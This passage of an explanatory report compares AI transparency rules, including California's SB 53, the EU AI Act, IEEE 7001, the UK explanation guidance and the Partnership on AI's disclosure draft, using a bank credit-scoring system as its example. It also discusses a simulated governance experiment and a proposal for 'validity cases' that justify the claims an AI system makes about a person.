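California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish its intended uses, the languages and kinds of output it supports, and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

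The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from these larger developers, including for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A bank could learn from these documents that a developer forbids using its model for credit decisions, but not how well the model makes them.

### Guidance on explanations and company reports

*Explaining decisions made with AI* is more useful for writing a refusal letter. The UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute published it in 2020, drawing partly on the citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. It describes six kinds of explanation, shown here with examples for a loan.

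| Kind of explanation | What the bank might tell an applicant |
|---|---|
| Rationale | The main reasons for the refusal, in plain language |
| Responsibility | Who runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which information about the applicant the system used, and where it came from |
| Fairness | What the bank did to prevent and detect bias |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is |
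| Impact | How the decision may affect the applicant, and how the bank considered this |

The organisation decides which kinds of explanation to prioritise based on the field, the impact on the person, the data, the urgency and the audience. The guidance also separates explanations of a particular outcome from explanations of how the organisation designed and runs the system. It sets no minimum explanation that every applicant must receive, and it is not itself law. The Information Commissioner's Office put it under review after Parliament changed the rules on automated decisions in 2025.

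Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, published draft recommendations in 2026 on what companies should disclose about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes the recommendations as a way to identify "material" information. In formal reporting, information is material if omitting or misstating it could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. Wallace works for the organisation and Allison-Hope advises it, so their account is not independent.

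Materiality offers a test of how much disclosure is enough, but the answer depends on the reader. Allison-Hope and Wallace's approach would favour telling a bank's shareholders where the serious risks lie and who on the board is responsible for them. Benchmark results would probably mean little to them, and neither the risk information nor the benchmark results would help an applicant the bank had refused. The recommendations were still open for comment at the end of September 2026.

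The next table compares the seven texts.

| Text | Who gets the information | When | Who checks | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers | With the system | For credit scoring, the provider, then the authorities | The deployer can interpret the output |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | On request | National authorities | "Clear and meaningful" |
| AI Act, Article 50 | People who encounter AI or its output | By first contact | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | A clear notice, label or mark |
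| Model Documentation Form | Firms that build on the model, and authorities | From the model's release; authorities on request | The AI Office | A complete and current form |
| SB 53 | The public and state authorities | At or before release, with later updates | California's attorney general | The listed items |
| UK explanation guidance | The person affected | Depends on the decision | The organisation; the regulator enforces the underlying law | Depends on the context |
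| Partnership on AI's draft | Investors and other readers of company reports | In regular reports | No set checker | Whatever is material |

### One credit-scoring system under both sets of rules

Suppose the bank buys a model to score loan applications, lets officers decide the borderline cases, and runs a chatbot to answer questions. The comparison assumes the high-risk rules already apply.

| What someone needs | IEEE 7001 | EU rules | Where they match or differ |
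|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant wants to know how scoring works | Users, level 1: accessible information | A notice that the bank uses the system; the supplier's instructions in a public database | Partial match, since the instructions address banks |
| An officer has to learn to use the scores | Users, level 2: interactive training material | Instructions, and training for staff who oversee the system | Both cover training, but only IEEE wants it to be interactive |
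| An applicant wants the reasons for a refusal | Users, level 3: a brief, immediate explanation | An explanation on request, including the system's role | Both cover reasons; Article 86 is silent on speed and IEEE on the system's role |
| An applicant asks what would have changed the result | Users, level 4: an answer about a given situation | Nothing specific in the AI Act; one possible form of explanation under the GDPR | IEEE is more specific |
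| An applicant wants a person to reconsider | Nothing | A review by the lender, under the Consumer Credit Directive | IEEE is silent |
| An assessor wants to check the tests | Certifiers: from a specification up to source code | Technical documentation | Both cover documents; the EU requires no outside assessor here |
| An investigator wants to reconstruct a score | Investigators, level 2: a log of inputs and outputs; level 4: reasons too | Automatic logs, normally kept for at least six months | The EU is silent on reasons, and IEEE's levels on how long to keep the log |
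| A lawyer wants to see how the firms manage risk | Quality management, an ethical risk assessment, governance and audit trails | The provider's quality management; the bank's assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Similar documents, but the EU does not promise the lawyer access |
| A customer talks to the chatbot | Public, level 1: the system identifies itself | Article 50: the same | Match |

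Meeting one set of rules is therefore poor evidence of meeting the other. A supplier that logs reasons but deletes them after 30 days might claim level 4 for investigators while breaking the EU rule. Another that keeps inputs and scores for six months may satisfy the EU rule but get no higher than level 2.

Since the July amendment, the EU rules have also been less strict about how much the bank's staff know about AI. Providers and deployers must "support the development of" their staff's knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level.

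### What the rules leave unanswered

The AI Act, IEEE 7001 and the UK guidance all leave open which level of transparency suits which risk. The AI Act classifies systems by use and applies the same wording to every system in a category, so a €300 overdraft and a large mortgage both require "clear and meaningful" explanations. IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency but no rule for choosing between them. The UK guidance has the most helpful list of considerations, but two banks could weigh its five factors and still send customers very different letters explaining their decisions.

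The rules also give little guidance on how to build an explanation, and a gap between two articles makes this worse. Article 13 ties the degree of transparency to the duties in one part of the Act. That part includes the bank's duty to notify applicants but not its Article 86 duty to explain. The instructions have to cover explanation features only "where applicable". A supplier could therefore argue that a model with no such feature complies, even though the bank that bought it owes applicants an explanation. The bank could reply that nobody can interpret a score without some account of its causes. The bank's argument seems stronger, but settling the matter in the contract would be much cheaper than disputing it later.

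It can be equally unclear who in the supply chain must provide the information. As amended, Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with an AI model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The European Parliament and Council added fines for breaches. But the bank is not a party to that agreement and must rely on what the provider passes on.

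A bank can unintentionally become a provider if it starts using a general-purpose chatbot to assess people's creditworthiness, because this gives the system a high-risk purpose. The bank then takes on the provider's duties, and the chatbot's original provider must give it technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. The original provider does not have to do this if it has clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank could then have to meet the provider's duties without the documentation.

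Finally, the bank has to prove that it complied. It could use a lawyer's opinion, a readability score or a test on applicants to show that an explanation is "clear", and these might well disagree. Autischer and colleagues conclude that an assessment catalogue like the one they used on the emotion recognition system cannot replace harmonised standards as proof. The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. These guidelines would cover the supplier's instructions but not the bank's explanations under Article 86.

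### Are the rules open on purpose?

Defenders of these texts can reply that the wording is deliberately general, because one law has to cover credit models, medical devices and chatbots, including kinds nobody has built yet. Bell and colleagues partly agree, saying that one reason rules are vague is that transparency is hard to standardise across fields as different as self-driving cars and predictive modelling. But they object that such rules leave technologists to work out how to comply. Many of the designers who read IEEE 7001's levels had a similar complaint.

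An experiment in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) gives some evidence on whether general wording fits many systems. It examined NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to governing AI that treats transparency as one of several concerns. A language model, GPT-5.5, played four people at a lender: a senior executive, the executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager and the person who runs the system.

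Each simulated employee applied the framework to two systems, a conventional model that scores loan applications and a language-model assistant that helps staff assess them. For each system, they dealt with three problems: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and staff who had begun to rely too heavily on the system. Five runs of each combination gave 4 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 120 responses. A language model then scored them separately. "Governance value" meant that the work improved the organisation's ability to notice, decide or correct something, and "risk reduction" required a concrete way the work would make harm less likely or less severe.

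| Result | Scoring model, out of 60 | Language-model assistant, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The framework fully fitted the system | 60 | 33 |
| Governance value | 27 | 30 |
| Plausible risk reduction | 17 | 5 |

The same general text fitted the scoring model every time but the assistant only just over half the time. A manager can inspect and change the scoring model's thresholds, validation results and reason codes. The assistant's risks depend partly on how officers read its summaries and whether they still check the original files. When the problem was overreliance on the assistant, the framework fully fitted the system in 16 of 20 responses, but none of the 20 showed a plausible reduction in risk.

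An employee's position mattered even more. All 30 of the senior executive's responses had governance value, compared with 18 for the line executive, six for the middle manager and three for the person running the system. Simons and Broniatowski attribute this to authority, since the people closest to the system can write reports and controls but often can't stop its use or pay for a correction. On this account, more detailed transparency levels would not help an officer who notices a fault and has nobody to take it to.

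This evidence has serious limits. No real employees took part, and a scenario that gives executives more authority naturally lets them act on what they learn. Simons and Broniatowski present the exercise as a stress test, not a prediction of how organisations behave. They also tested only one framework, so they can't show that a more specific one would have fitted the assistant better.

Interviews with designers suggest that general wording does cause difficulty, even though all 120 language model responses got full marks for turning the framework into tasks suited to the role. The interviews are better evidence on this question because the model's responses never show uncertainty about who is responsible for what.

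### The validity case

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, October 2026) proposes keeping the rules general but requiring much more of the institutions that rely on AI systems. An institution would write a "validity case" for each important claim that a system makes about a person. It would state the claim and show what the data mean, what could undermine the inference, why the evidence applies to the people concerned, what use the evidence justifies, who responds to challenges, and when reliance on the system must change.

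The main example is an employer whose model predicts how long people will stay in a job. Managers read a low score as a lack of diligence and reject the applicant. The model may predict retention well without measuring diligence, and neither predicting retention nor measuring diligence would show that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. A bank makes a similar mistake if it treats a predicted default as proof that someone is irresponsible with money.

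Disclosing the model's calculation would not expose this kind of mistake. Suppose a credit score rises with the number of years an applicant has lived at the same address. Family wealth, which the model doesn't see, makes people both more settled and more likely to repay. In a simple linear model, leaving out wealth changes the weight on address like this:

change in weight = effect of wealth × (covariance of years and wealth ÷ variance of years)

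If a year at the same address really adds 1 point, €10,000 of wealth adds 4 points, and each extra year goes with an average of €5,000 more wealth, the model will give each year 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 points. The bank can truthfully tell an applicant that a recent move lowered their score, which might satisfy both IEEE's level 3 and Article 86. But two of the three points for each year reflect wealth, so the bank has no grounds for concluding that moving house made the applicant that much less reliable.

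Unlike a transparency level, a validity case specifies what should happen when the evidence falls short:

| What the assessor finds | What the institution must do |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it |
| The claim makes sense, but the evidence is too weak | Get more evidence, narrow the use or stop relying on the claim |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Keep to that use and monitor it |
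| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions |

The proposal also divides the work between providers, who supply evidence of what the system can do and where it fails, and deployers, who justify the local use and the decisions they base on it. This would fill part of the supply-chain gap, since the bank could not rely only on its supplier's test results.

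Mukundan and colleagues reject any universal accuracy threshold and ask the assessor to justify the standard for each claim, considering how severe and reversible the errors are. That is reasonable for rules that cover both overdrafts and medical treatment, but two assessors might still demand different evidence for the same loan model. Mukundan and colleagues say that researchers still have to test how consistent assessors are with one another.

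A rule can specify what a person must receive without specifying the technology, as American credit law does. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give specific reasons, whether or not it used AI. Bell and colleagues cite one of the standard codes that lenders use, "U4: Too many recently opened accounts with balances". An applicant or an inspector can easily see whether a letter contains a reason. But the applicant can't learn from the code how many accounts would have been acceptable, and the inspector needs the lender's records to check that the stated reason was the real one.
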